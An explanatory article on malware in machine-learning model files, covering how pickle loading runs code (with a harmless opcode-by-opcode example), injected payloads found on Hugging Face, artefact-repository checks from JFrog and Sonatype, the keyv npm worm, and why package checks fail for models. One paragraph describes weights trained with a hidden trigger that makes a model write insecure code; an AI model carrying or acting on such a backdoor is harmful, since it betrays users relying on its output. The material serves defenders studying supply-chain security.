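# Scanning machine-learning model files for malware: why antivirus and artefact-repository tools miss threats

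## What is in a model file, and how can loading it run code?

A machine-learning model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. A program that has the weights and a description of how to combine them can classify a photograph, transcribe speech or continue a text. Training from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so many companies start from a published model. They download it as one or more files and open it with a software library. With some file formats, opening the file runs code that the publisher chose. Companies screen outside software mostly with antivirus programs and internal package stores, but those tools were designed for programs and packages.

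People usually download models from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish a model. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than 1.8 million models, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each model has its own repository, a project folder with the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer files that a language model needs to split text into pieces, and sometimes Python code.

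Many companies put an artefact repository, such as JFrog Artifactory or Sonatype Nexus, between the model hub and their developers. The repository stores and distributes a software team's built files (artefacts). When a developer requests a file from outside, the repository fetches it, keeps a copy and serves that copy from then on. Kellas and colleagues note that companies reach model hubs through such mirrors as well as directly. The repository is an obvious place for a security check because a file that comes this way passes through it before reaching anyone's machine.

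A developer loads a model by calling a loader, the library code that opens the file and rebuilds the model in memory. In PyTorch, the main library for building models, the loader is a function named `torch.load`. Saving a model turns objects in memory into a sequence of bytes, and loading reverses this in a step called deserialisation. The amount of work the loader has to do and the risk of loading the file both depend on the file's format.

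### Files that hold data and files that hold instructions

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based ones, which restrict a file to a fixed layout, and code-based ones, which let a file carry instructions for rebuilding complex objects.

Safetensors is a simple data format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, the instruction format described below. Hugging Face contributed it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Hugging Face's *safetensors* describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which comes next and is written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. The header lists every tensor (a block of weights arranged in rows and columns, or in more dimensions) with its number type, its shape and the positions where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the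 file is weights. The loader reads the header, goes to each position and copies the numbers. The format has no field for naming a function to call, so a publisher cannot request one. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit, commissioned by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution.

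GGUF, a format built for fast loading and popular for large language models, follows the same principle with more fields. ggml's *gguf.md* specifies that a file consists of a four-byte signature, a version number, two counts, a list of named settings, a table of tensors and then the weights. Each setting has one of thirteen types, all of which are numbers, true-or-false values, text or lists of these. One required setting gives the model's architecture, such as "llama", and the program that opens the file must already contain code for that architecture. In data formats generally, the file supplies numbers and labels, and the code comes from software that the user has installed separately.

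A file in pickle, Python's own format for saved objects, is instead a program, and loading the file runs it. PyTorch's `torch.save` uses pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes how, since version 1.6, `torch.save` has wrapped the result in an uncompressed ZIP archive. Inside the archive, the `data` folder holds the weights as raw numbers, and the `data.pkl` file holds the pickle program that rebuilds the model's objects around them. In a large PyTorch file, nearly every byte is therefore data that doesn't run, and the instructions are in one small file within the archive.

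Some formats are harder to classify. Kellas and colleagues group TorchScript and H5 (a format associated with the Keras library) with pickle, because all three permit executable metadata or callbacks during loading. They describe TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX as open to abuse in specific settings, but say no attacks have been observed. The division concerns only the loader, so a data file can still hold text that another program interprets later, such as the chat template that formats a conversation for a language model.

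### The pickle machine

The part of Python that opens a pickle is a small interpreter, which its developers call the pickle machine. It reads a sequence of one-byte instructions, or opcodes, some followed by an argument such as a number or a piece of text. It keeps objects in two areas of memory, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile of objects, and most opcodes either put something on top or take something off. The memo is a numbered list where the machine can keep an object for later use. The comments in Python's source code titled *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module* say that the machine executes each opcode once, from first to last, and has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

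Pickle's virtual machine cannot add two numbers itself, but some of its opcodes can run Python code outside it, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explains.

The GLOBAL opcode imports a function or class. Two names follow it, one for a module (a unit of Python code) and one for the function or class inside that module. The machine imports the module, finds the function or class and puts it on the stack. A newer variant, STACK_GLOBAL, takes the two names from the stack. Anything a pickle imports this way is called a global. Importing a module can itself have effects, because Python runs the module's top-level code the first time it imports it. The module must be available on the user's computer.

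The REDUCE opcode takes a function or class and a tuple (a fixed group of values) off the stack. It calls the function or class with those values as arguments and puts the result back on the stack. By default, the machine will import and call any function it can find.

BUILD takes a saved state from the top of the stack and applies it to the existing object beneath it. If that object has a method named `__setstate__`, the machine calls the method with the saved state; if not, it copies the saved values into the object's attributes. Python's standard manual page, *pickle*, gives a harmless example, a class that reads a text file line by line. An open file cannot go into a pickle, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number. When the object is loaded, its `__setstate__` method reopens the file on disk and reads forward to that line. Other opcodes add entries to lists and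 dictionaries, and Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can use these to change objects that belong to the running Python program and not to the model.

STOP ends the program. The machine takes whatever object is on top of the stack and returns it as the loaded result.

Python's developers accepted this risk deliberately, so a patch is unlikely to remove it. According to the source comments, Python 2.3 abandoned "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties, and the developers removed the checks that earlier versions had made.

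### A harmless example, opcode by opcode

The manual page for Python's pickle module includes a complete pickle, 35 bytes long, that does nothing worse than print a greeting. With `\n` standing for a line break, it reads:

`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

It uses `os.system`, a standard Python function that runs a line of text as an operating system command, and `echo`, a command that prints the text after it. The security firm SensePost has traced how the machine processes these bytes, and the table below shows the same steps.

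| Bytes | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cos\nsystem\n` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and pushes its function `system` | `os.system` |
| `(` | MARK | Pushes a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'\n` | STRING | Pushes the text | `os.system`, marker, `'echo hello world'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a tuple and removes the marker | `os.system`, `('echo hello world',)` |
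| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `os.system` with the text and pushes the result | `0` |
| `.` | STOP | Takes the top object and returns it | empty |

A user who passes these bytes to Python's loading function sees "hello world" and then a 0. The bytes contain no model, but they make Python run a command that prints the greeting at the REDUCE step, before loading finishes. The 0 is the command's exit status, which by convention means success, and the loading function returns it as the loaded "object".

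Qin and colleagues describe three stages in loading a pickle-based model: the library's loader finds the pickle program inside the file, the pickle machine runs it, and the resulting objects make up the model. Any function calls in that program happen during the second stage, before the user can give the model any input. Loading a model just to look at its structure therefore still runs any code in the pickle program. Python's command-line tool for displaying a pickle also executes the file, so the manual recommends `pickletools` for files from untrusted sources.

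Getting a 0 instead of a model would make a victim suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates a simple way to avoid this. It starts with an ordinary pickle that contains a line of text and adds a few opcodes at the front. These import `exec`, a built-in function that runs any Python code given to it as text, and call it with a print command. On loading, Python prints the injected message and then returns the original text. This works because the result of `exec` stays at the bottom of the stack, the original opcodes build their object on top of it, and STOP returns only the top item.

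Using `exec` also gets around the limits of the pickle machine. A pickle can name a function but cannot contain the function's code, and it cannot loop or branch. Text passed to `exec` can do anything Python can. Trail of Bits used this kind of injection on an existing PyTorch model, so that loading the model listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server.

Attackers have published such files on Hugging Face. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes several PyTorch files there that ran shell commands when `torch.load` opened them. Two were 495 bytes each, too small for a useful model, and contained a single command that downloaded a script and ran it without writing it to disk. The script was meant to install a program for controlling the machine remotely. PyTorch has since changed `torch.load` so that, from version 2.6 on, it accepts only a short list of functions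 and classes by default. It would therefore refuse both these files and the greeting, unless the user or a library switches the restriction off.

### Why ordinary models need the same instructions

GLOBAL and REDUCE appear in harmless model files as well as in attacks, because it is hard to save even a plain model without them.

PyTorch recommends that developers save a model's weights as a state dict, a table of names and tensors. The table is an `OrderedDict`, a Python dictionary with extra operations for ordering its entries. Pickle has dedicated opcodes for simple types such as numbers, lists and basic dictionaries, but not for `OrderedDict`, so loading the file requires importing the class by name and calling it. Zhou (2024) showed a disassembly of such a pickle at the Black Hat Asia security conference. GLOBAL fetches `OrderedDict` from the module `collections`, the next steps push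 an empty tuple, and REDUCE calls the class to make an empty dictionary, which later opcodes fill. This is the same pattern as the greeting, with a different name and arguments.

The general reason is that pickle saves functions and classes by name. When Python saves an object of a class that a programmer wrote, it stores the class's name and the object's data, but not the class's code. Developers can then fix a bug in the class and still open files saved before the fix. A class may also define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments needed to recreate the object. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the pickle, and the machine calls the function when it loads the file. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library whose tensor class registers a function that reads weights from a file. A research group that invents a new kind of layer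 can therefore save a model containing it without waiting for anyone to extend the format.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered their models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class outside PyTorch's default list. They counted 36 such functions and classes, many from major libraries such as numpy. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand 21 files that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. YOLO files need `builtins.getattr`, a function that fetches a named part of an object, to rebuild pieces of the model. An attacker can use the same function to get hold of something dangerous without naming it directly.

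Whether a function call in a model file is malicious depends on what it does with its arguments and whether rebuilding a model could plausibly require it. The presence of code is not a sign of malice, and even the function's name is often not enough to tell. This is a problem for any scanner or restricted loader that relies on a list of blocked or permitted names.

### How much pickle is still in use

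Some publishers still distribute pickle files, though most of these problems would be gone if they had all switched to safetensors. Qin and colleagues collected 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They searched these for 13 file extensions that may indicate pickle and found 10,125 files. Because an extension is weak evidence of a file's format, they then checked the files. Hugging Face's pickle scanner had already returned a valid result for 8,859 of them, which the researchers accepted as confirmation of the format. They tested the rest themselves, for instance by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container. After excluding 580 files that did not need pickle and one that was inaccessible, they had 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the repositories collected. The most popular of these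 files had 7.2 million monthly downloads, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Kellas and colleagues had found a far higher share, 44.9%, in March 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the use of pickle collapsed within about a year. The earlier survey covered 16,661 popular repositories of any age and identified the format by file extension, while the later one covered only new repositories. The likely explanation is that most publishers of new, popular models have stopped using pickle while many older pickle models remain in circulation.

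Kellas and colleagues report more than 2.1 billion downloads a month from repositories that contain pickle files. That figure overstates the exposure, since many of these repositories also offer a safetensors copy, and a user may load only that one. But more than 400 million of the downloads were from repositories that offer pickle and no alternative. Roughly one in eleven of the new repositories still contains a file that is a program.

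### Malicious code and trained-in behaviour

For the purposes of scanning, malicious code in a model is code in the model's files that does something on the user's computer that the user did not intend and that rebuilding the model does not require. This definition covers every file in a repository, including any Python scripts that come with the weights. In Qin and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot access the victim's system or tamper with the victim's software, and can only publish a file on a hub and wait for someone to load it. According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers have found payloads on Hugging Face that gather details about the machine, steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands.

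Harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the weights is a separate problem. A person who controls a model's training can teach it to answer normally until a certain phrase appears, and then to write insecure code or misread an image. The file need not contain a suspicious function name, a command or an address to contact, because the behaviour is stored in the same numbers that produce the model's normal answers. Converting the file to safetensors does not remove the behaviour, since the format keeps the numbers unchanged and its loader does not check their values. Malware scanners search for known bytes, imports and calls, and are not built to tell poisoned weights from sound ones. Detecting poisoned weights requires testing how the model behaves or studying its internals. However, Trail of Bits pointed out that code injected into a pickle could also alter the model during loading,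 depending on the time of day or the name of the computer. A scanner has some chance of finding this kind of attack because the code that changes the model is in the file.

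## What do artefact repositories check in a software package?

A software package is a compressed archive of code with a manifest, a short file that lists the package's name, version and the other packages it needs. Developers publish packages on public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and attackers publish malicious ones there too. Sonatype, which sells protection against them, counted 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*.

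JFrog and Sonatype both offer add-ons that check packages as they enter a company's repository. JFrog's add-on, Curation, works with its Artifactory repository. Sonatype supports its add-on, Repository Firewall, on both Artifactory and its own Nexus Repository.

### One request through the repository

Suppose a developer's project needs version 6.0.0 of keyv, a popular JavaScript library for storing data. The company has set up npm's command-line tool to get packages from Artifactory instead of the public registry. Curation checks each package before it is downloaded, so a rejected package never enters Artifactory, according to JFrog's *Curation*.

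Curation looks up the package's name and version in the JFrog Catalog, a database of facts about public packages. JFrog has already scanned most packages soon after their release appeared on the registry, so a request usually triggers only a lookup. This is why a decision takes about 100 milliseconds on average, the figure given in JFrog's *Features and Capabilities*.

If Artifactory already holds a copy of the file, Curation can also compare checksums. A SHA-256 checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file, so changing the file changes the checksum. Curation blocks the package if the stored copy's checksum differs from the one in the Catalog. By default, it skips this check when the Catalog has no checksum for that version, according to JFrog's *List of Available Conditions*. A match shows that the company has the same file as everyone else, but it is no evidence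 that the file is harmless, because a malicious release also has a valid checksum.

Curation then checks the package against the company's policies. Each policy has one condition, such as "this version has a known vulnerability", and one action, either to block the package or to record what blocking would have done. If every policy passes, npm receives the file. If one fails, npm receives JFrog's error code for a blocked download, unless the company has switched on a fallback that returns the highest version that passes all the policies, without notifying the developer. Someone who needs the blocked version can ask for a waiver, and Curation logs the decision either way.

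Sonatype's firewall quarantines a component that violates a policy and warns the requester. Sonatype's *Managing the Quarantine* adds that the firewall also quarantines new components when the policy server is unavailable. JFrog's scanner, Xray, examines a package that is missing from the JFrog Catalog when it is first requested. JFrog's *On-Demand Curation* notes that a policy blocks the request during the scan only if an administrator has selected that option.

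Packages already in a repository face less strict controls than new ones. According to JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories*, policies apply to cached copies only if a particular setting is switched on. Sonatype audits the components a repository already holds but quarantines only new ones. Both choices keep existing builds working, but a package that is found to be malicious after passing the initial checks can remain available inside the company.

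### Facts already on record

The simplest conditions compare a package with a list. One such list is the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in which each flaw has a CVE number and usually a severity score. A company can block every version that has a flaw above a certain score, or every version affected by a particular CVE. It can also block packages whose licences impose terms its lawyers will not accept, and keep its own lists of approved and banned packages.

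Lists of known malware work in the same way. JFrog's list draws on the company's own scanners, a daily review of newly reported attacks, and public databases such as the Open Source Security Foundation's. These lists give few false alarms because someone has already examined each entry. They can't catch a malicious release in its first hours, before anyone has added it. Vulnerability records don't help either, because they mostly describe accidental flaws in legitimate software.

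### Age, names and version numbers

Several of Curation's conditions depend only on a package's history. They can block a version more than two years old with no successor, a version more than 180 days older than the latest release, a package that has only ever had one version, or a version that has reached its end of life and no longer gets security fixes. Most of these are signs of neglect and have little to do with malice. The important condition for malware blocks "immature" versions, which are those younger than a set number of days.

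JFrog's scanners also look for two tricks with package names, which a scanner can catch without opening the code. Typosquatting means giving a malicious package a name very close to a popular one, in the hope that someone will mistype. Dependency confusion targets companies that use private packages. The attacker publishes a package with the same name as a private one on the public registry and gives it an implausibly high version number. If a build tool looks in both places and picks the highest version, it installs the attacker's package.

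### What the code does

An npm manifest can name a script for npm to run during installation, so simply installing a package may execute code, much as loading a pickle does. JFrog treats this as a warning sign. Its other scanners search the package's files for specific behaviours, which JFrog's *Malicious Package Detection* lists:

- obfuscated code, which the author has scrambled to make it hard to read
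- functions such as `eval` that run text as code
- downloading a program and executing it
- opening a shell for a remote attacker
- reading password files, browser passwords or environment variables, where developers often keep credentials
- generating domain names, mining cryptocurrency, or sending data to services that attackers like to use for stolen information

Legitimate packages also do some of these things. Developer tools read environment variables, and libraries with compiled components often download those components during installation. A scanner that blocked every package with one of these features would frustrate many users.

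A study by Databricks, a data and AI company, gives some idea of how common these features are. It covered about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, 72% showed signs of concealed code and 30% downloaded another component. Attackers had added or changed an installation script in 78% of the versions that hijacked an existing package, compared with 4% of the packages they had created themselves. A new package has no earlier version to differ from, which may explain part of that gap. The study counted only packages that Databricks' own scanner had flagged and another source had confirmed, so it probably overstates how often malware has features that scanners can find. These shares also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because they describe only malicious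 packages.

Attackers can also avoid a check once they know about it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of downloads that used no installation script. Its malicious code ran instead when a program used the library.

### From warning signs to a verdict

No single sign is enough to tell whether a package is malicious, so JFrog combines its scanners' results into a maliciousness score for each new or updated package and uses that score to decide what to do next.

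| Score | What JFrog does | When Xray's online service lists a malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | Adds the package to the malware database automatically and tells the registry's maintainers | 2 to 4 hours after the package's creation or update |
| Somewhat high | Has a researcher inspect the package and mark it as malicious or clean | 1 to 3 days after the first scan |
| Low | Treats the package as safe | Never, unless another source reports it |

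JFrog does this continuously for npm, PyPI and NuGet, among others, and also scans models on Hugging Face. For several other registries, including RubyGems and crates.io, it lists only known malware, because it found few or no malicious packages there.

Sonatype puts more weight on whether a release is unusual for its project or registry. Good (2022), in *The Magic Behind Over 101,000 Malicious Packages Discovered and Blocked*, compares the method to a credit card fraud check that reacts to a purchase in an unexpected country. Machine-learning software examines the project's behaviour, name and other activity for anything unusual, then rates each release as normal or suspicious. Sonatype's *Intercept open source malware with AI-powered behavioral analysis* reports more than 60 signals but does not list them.

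Sonatype and JFrog differ most in how they treat doubtful cases. Sonatype's firewall blocks a suspicious release until a researcher confirms that it is malicious or clears it, and can then release a cleared package from quarantine automatically. JFrog does not count a package with a somewhat high score as malicious until a researcher has decided, which can take three days, so a customer who relies on the malware list alone could install it during the review. Sonatype's approach prevents this but delays some harmless releases. It is hard to say how many, because neither JFrog's account of its scoring nor Good's account of Sonatype's gives a false-positive or false-negative rate.

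### Why waiting a few days works

A company can also protect itself without a better scanner by refusing any version less than a few days old. The malicious version 6.0.0 of keyv, the package in the example above, shows why this works. Likhith (2026) reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute in *ChainDrop npm Worm*.

On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and added two files to the project's source code. The project's release system built version 6.0.0 and published it on npm at 09:35 UTC, with a valid signed record of where it came from. Apart from the version number, the release differed from the previous pre-release version only in the two files and the manifest lines that included them and told npm to run one of them during installation. That script started a large obfuscated program, which stole credentials and used them to publish infected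 versions of other people's packages. Within four hours the worm had spread to 444 packages.

This release would have passed most of the checks described so far. The name was right, the package had a long history and more than 150 million downloads a week, and no vulnerability record or malware list could have included a version that was minutes old. The main clues were the installation script and the obfuscated file, which automated scanners did catch. StepSecurity, Likhith's firm, flagged the wave of infected releases within minutes of publication. The first public alarm came at 10:17, on a related project, and npm reverted keyv to an earlier version at around 11:15.

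The malicious version was therefore the current one for about 100 minutes. JFrog's automatic verdicts take two to four hours, so at that speed a verdict would have arrived after npm had acted. A rule to wait a day before accepting new releases would have kept it out. A company whose repository fetched the release during those 100 minutes may still have had a copy afterwards, and Microsoft advised organisations to check their artefact repositories and clear their caches.

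This timing is fairly typical. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing npm and PyPI packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

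Waiting to use a new release works because other people find the problems first. Security firms scan new releases as they appear, even if nobody has installed them, and users of a popular package notice when something breaks. The drawback for a company that waits is that it runs slightly older software. JFrog's *Stop Risky Components Entering Your Software Supply Chain* describes a 14-day hold, during which JFrog Curation can serve an older version. A hold would also delay urgent security fixes, so JFrog lets customers exempt a version that fixes a known vulnerability in their own repositories.

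Package installers have also adopted a minimum release age. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, Bun followed in October, and npm in February 2026. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default since version 11, but that this default allows a release less than a day old when no older version fits the request.

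Socket reports that critics call the delay "security theater" because a patient attacker can outlast it. That is too harsh for the hijacks in Santos-Grueiro's sample, because an attacker who takes over a famous package has to act quickly, before the real maintainer notices. But those 12 cases are attacks that somebody found and documented, and such a sample tends to miss quieter ones. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. A 14-day wait offers little protection against a package that nobody reports for months.

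### What the checks take for granted

These methods depend on several features that most packages share, and that their designers had little reason to question.

JavaScript and Python packages usually contain source code that people can read. A scanner can search it for a call to `eval`, and an analyst can compare two releases and find, as with keyv, that only three files differ. Obfuscation is suspicious only because most packages are readable.

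Releases also form an ordered series, with version numbers and dates. Repositories need this order to compare a release with the latest version, spot an implausibly high version number or fall back on an older version. Vulnerability records rely on it too, because they identify affected software by a range of versions.

A third assumption is that a package declares what it depends on. Each dependency in the manifest leads to a separate request, which the repository can check in the same way. ChainDrop showed that this assumption can fail even for packages. Its installation script downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, directly from GitHub and used it to start the malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found code in the worm that would add one line to the manifest, naming a dependency for npm to fetch from GitHub, but did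 not see this method in use. Neither download passes through a repository that handles only requests to the npm registry.

Packages are small as well, which is partly why JFrog can scan every new npm release within hours. The main malicious file in keyv was less than a megabyte and still stood out. Larger files already cause some trouble. JFrog warns that a big container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) can time out on its first request while the Catalog processes the scan results. The Catalog keeps those results for an hour, so a build system that waits longer before retrying may time out again.

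Finally, the checks rely on a package having many users. A waiting period is useful only if somebody examines the release in the meantime, and some packages get far more attention than others. In the Databricks study, hijacked versions of legitimate packages made up 7% of the malicious packages but more than 99% of the recorded downloads. Somebody is likely to raise an alarm quickly in those cases. For a package with a few dozen users, two weeks without a complaint is weak evidence that it is safe.

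## Why do package checks fail on models from a hub?

Artifactory and Nexus Repository can fetch models from Hugging Face much as they fetch packages from npm. JFrog's *Supported Technologies* lists Hugging Face among the public sources that Curation covers, and most of Curation's conditions nominally apply to it. But a model repository lacks many of the features those conditions depend on, so some checks have nothing to examine and others produce results that mean little.

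| Check | What it uses in a package | What it meets on a model hub |
|---|---|---|
| CVE lookup | A public record linking a flaw to a range of versions | No such records for models |
| Version age | The release date of a numbered version | A series of dated changes, some of which affect only the documentation |
| Single version | The number of releases under one name | One release or dozens, depending on what counts as a version |
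| Checksum against a catalogue | One official file for each version | Official files for originals, but none for private or newly altered copies |
| Name similarity | A name almost the same as a popular one | Many honest variants with almost the same name |
| Install-time code | A script named in the manifest | No installation step, and function calls during loading even in harmless files |
| Dependencies | A manifest listing other packages | Optional labels naming a parent model, and model names buried in program code |
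| Popularity | Many users who notice problems | Download and like counts that a publisher can inflate |

### What counts as a version

A Hugging Face repository is a Git repository, and most programmers use Git to track changes to source code. Each saved set of changes is a commit, which Git identifies by a long string calculated from the repository's contents and history. A tag names one commit, while a branch is a name that moves forward with each new commit. The default branch is called `main`. A new commit doesn't necessarily change the weights. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) gives examples of commits that change the README file, the tokenizer or the configuration.

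Developers usually request a model by its publisher's name and its own name, without specifying a commit. The library then fetches whatever `main` points to at that moment, so two people who load the same model a week apart may get different weights. npm does not let a publisher replace the contents of a released version, so everyone who installs that version gets the same file.

Artifactory organises its storage the way Git does. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* calls branches "integration versions" and tags and commits "release versions". When a request doesn't include a revision, Artifactory saves the latest files under `main` in a folder with a timestamp. A company can therefore end up with several different sets of files from `main`.

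Hugging Face has no official scheme for numbering versions, as Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. Publishers put version numbers in the model's name, if anywhere, and give each release its own repository. Among 52,227 language models, the researchers counted 148 naming conventions. Of the changes to weight files, 40.87% were reflected in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Some names distinguished major from minor versions, but the types of change did not differ significantly between the two.

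These habits make Curation's single-version condition almost meaningless. If each release counts as a version, nearly every model has only one, because its successor is in another repository. Counting commits instead would give a model three versions after two corrections to its README.

Age is ambiguous for similar reasons. Curation measures it from a version's release date, which has no obvious counterpart on a model hub. A 14-day hold counted from the latest commit would delay a two-year-old model after a typo fix, while one counted from the repository's creation would miss a malicious file added to an old repository yesterday. Old age is also a weak warning sign, because finished weights don't need security updates the way a library does. JFrog doesn't offer its end-of-life condition for Hugging Face.

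### Vulnerability records

JFrog's *ML Models* marks CVE detection as not applicable to models, on the grounds that they "do not have traditional software vulnerabilities". This seems right. When a loader mishandles a file, the flaw is in the loader, so the CVE is filed against PyTorch or whichever library contains it. A company should check its version of PyTorch, but it won't learn anything about a particular model by doing so. A policy that blocks anything with a severe CVE will therefore let models through.

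The closest equivalent is Insights DB, a public database where the security company Protect AI records scan results for models on Hugging Face. It listed 16,977 flagged models in January 2026, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). Its entries cover unsafe files, hidden changes to a model's structure and operations that are unsafe when the model runs. Unlike a CVE, each entry reports what a scanner found in one model.

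### Checksums and altered copies

The sixteen package types JFrog lists for Curation's checksum condition do not include Hugging Face. For well-known originals, this looks like a gap in the product rather than a limit of the method, because a weight file has a checksum like any other file, and a commit's identifier already works as a fingerprint of the whole repository.

The method is less useful for the rest of the hub because so many models are altered versions of others. Ajibode and colleagues traced their 52,227 models to just 299 base models, or about 175 for each. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, changes the weights. Quantisation stores them at lower precision to save memory. Converting a PyTorch file to safetensors or GGUF can leave the weights unchanged but arranges the bytes differently. Each of these produces a new file with a new checksum,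 usually under a new name, and the original's catalogue entry does not cover it. An exact copy under a new name keeps the checksum of each file, so a tool could still recognise it by checksum but not by name.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at 24 models that other users had fine-tuned from one flagged model. The original, which they call lxyuan/distilbert-student, classifies the sentiment of a text and had more than 655,000 downloads. Insights DB had flagged it for running code when PyTorch loads it. Only four of the 24 fine-tuned models had moved to safetensors. Most of the 24 had no scan result, and several others had warnings about their pickle imports. The suspicious instructions may not have survived the fine-tuning, because saving a model normally writes a fresh pickle, but someone has to scan each new file to find out.

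These flags are weaker evidence than confirmed malware. Ultralytics/YOLO11 had the most direct descendants of any flagged model, with 100. Most of the "unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues inspected by hand and found harmless were also YOLO models. The 16,977 flagged models therefore probably include many false alarms.

Private models have no public record to look up. Artifactory can fetch them from Hugging Face with an access token and can also store models that a company has trained itself. But JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that the company's malware database depends mainly on scans of the public hub. A model that only one company holds is therefore unlikely to be in it. Palo Alto Networks' service has a similar limit. It accepts only public repositories, so *Scan a Hugging Face Model* tells customers to download a private model and scan it locally.

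Xray's checks also depend on which type of Artifactory repository holds the file. Artifactory has a dedicated type for Hugging Face models and a generic type that accepts any file. Xray recognises a model in a generic repository and adds it to the software inventory, but JFrog lists malware and licence detection as unavailable there. If a data scientist downloads a PyTorch file in a browser and uploads it to a generic repository for colleagues, the company has a record of the model, but Xray has not checked it for malware.

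### Code that runs without an installation

Models have no installation script for a scanner to examine. The nearest equivalent is loading the model. Even harmless pickle models call functions when they load, so a scanner has to judge what each call does.

Comparing releases is also harder than it was for keyv, where only three files had changed. Legitimate fine-tuning can change nearly every weight in a model, across several gigabytes. The comparison is useful only if a tool separates the small pickle program from the weights.

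Whether code runs can also depend on how a developer loads the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, may run Python files from the model's repository if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Nguyen and colleagues found programs that turned this setting on in the same line that named a flagged model. An artefact repository receives a request for files, but the request alone doesn't show how the developer's program will load them.

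The researchers examined 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, from 817 projects that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a step to verify the model's origin or remove unsafe content. A search for common patterns could have missed rare precautions, but the result suggests that few developers compensate when there is no check upstream.

### Dependencies that no manifest lists

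A Hugging Face model can have a `base_model` label naming its parent, but the label is only information for readers and search tools. Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,765 had this label, and 57 of those had a flagged parent. The models without the label may have been trained from scratch, or their publishers may have left it out.

Even an accurate label doesn't work like a package dependency. A program downloads the libraries it depends on separately, so a fixed version of a library can reach every program that uses it. A fully fine-tuned model usually contains its own altered copy of the parent's weights. If Hugging Face removes the parent, the descendants stay online with their files unchanged.

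JFrog's co-founder Yoav Landman described model files as "incomplete without Python and other packages they depend on", in CIOTechOutlook's *JFrog Introduces Native Integration For Hugging Face* (2023). Those packages are easier to control than the model files because they can go through the usual checks.

Links in the other direction, from a program to a model, are much harder to see. A program often names its model in a line of code and downloads it the first time it runs. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models named in 5,040 projects on GitHub, at 21,313 places in the code. The one named most often was a tiny test model from Hugging Face, so these figures do not measure use in finished products. They do show why reading manifests is not enough, since a package can pass every check on its way into a company and then download a model not listed in its manifest.

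That later download goes through Artifactory only if somebody has configured the machine to send Hugging Face requests there. Otherwise it goes straight to the hub. Sonatype (2025) calls these direct downloads "shadow downloads" and reports a 32.8% increase during 2024, although that figure covers open-source components in general.

### Names that look almost right

Similar names are a useful warning on npm because a legitimate publisher has little reason to give a package almost the same name as a famous one. On a model hub, legitimate publishers do this all the time. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 2 will probably put "llama-2" in the new model's name, and someone who converts it to GGUF may change only the ending.

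In 2025 researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded. They identified 1,574 potentially malicious imitations, but only 10.4% of these, or about 164, had suspicious and harmful characteristics. A rule that blocked every close match would therefore stop roughly nine models without those characteristics for each one that had them. The comparison would have missed imitations of models outside the top 100. The researchers also checked 127,011 organisation accounts and found 302 whose names followed a squatting pattern, 4.8% of them with explicit malicious intent.

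A name check cannot detect a malicious model if an attacker has taken over the full name of a legitimate one. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed how this could happen on Hugging Face, where a model's full name consists of an account name and a model name. When an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old model name, and programs that still requested the original would receive the replacement.

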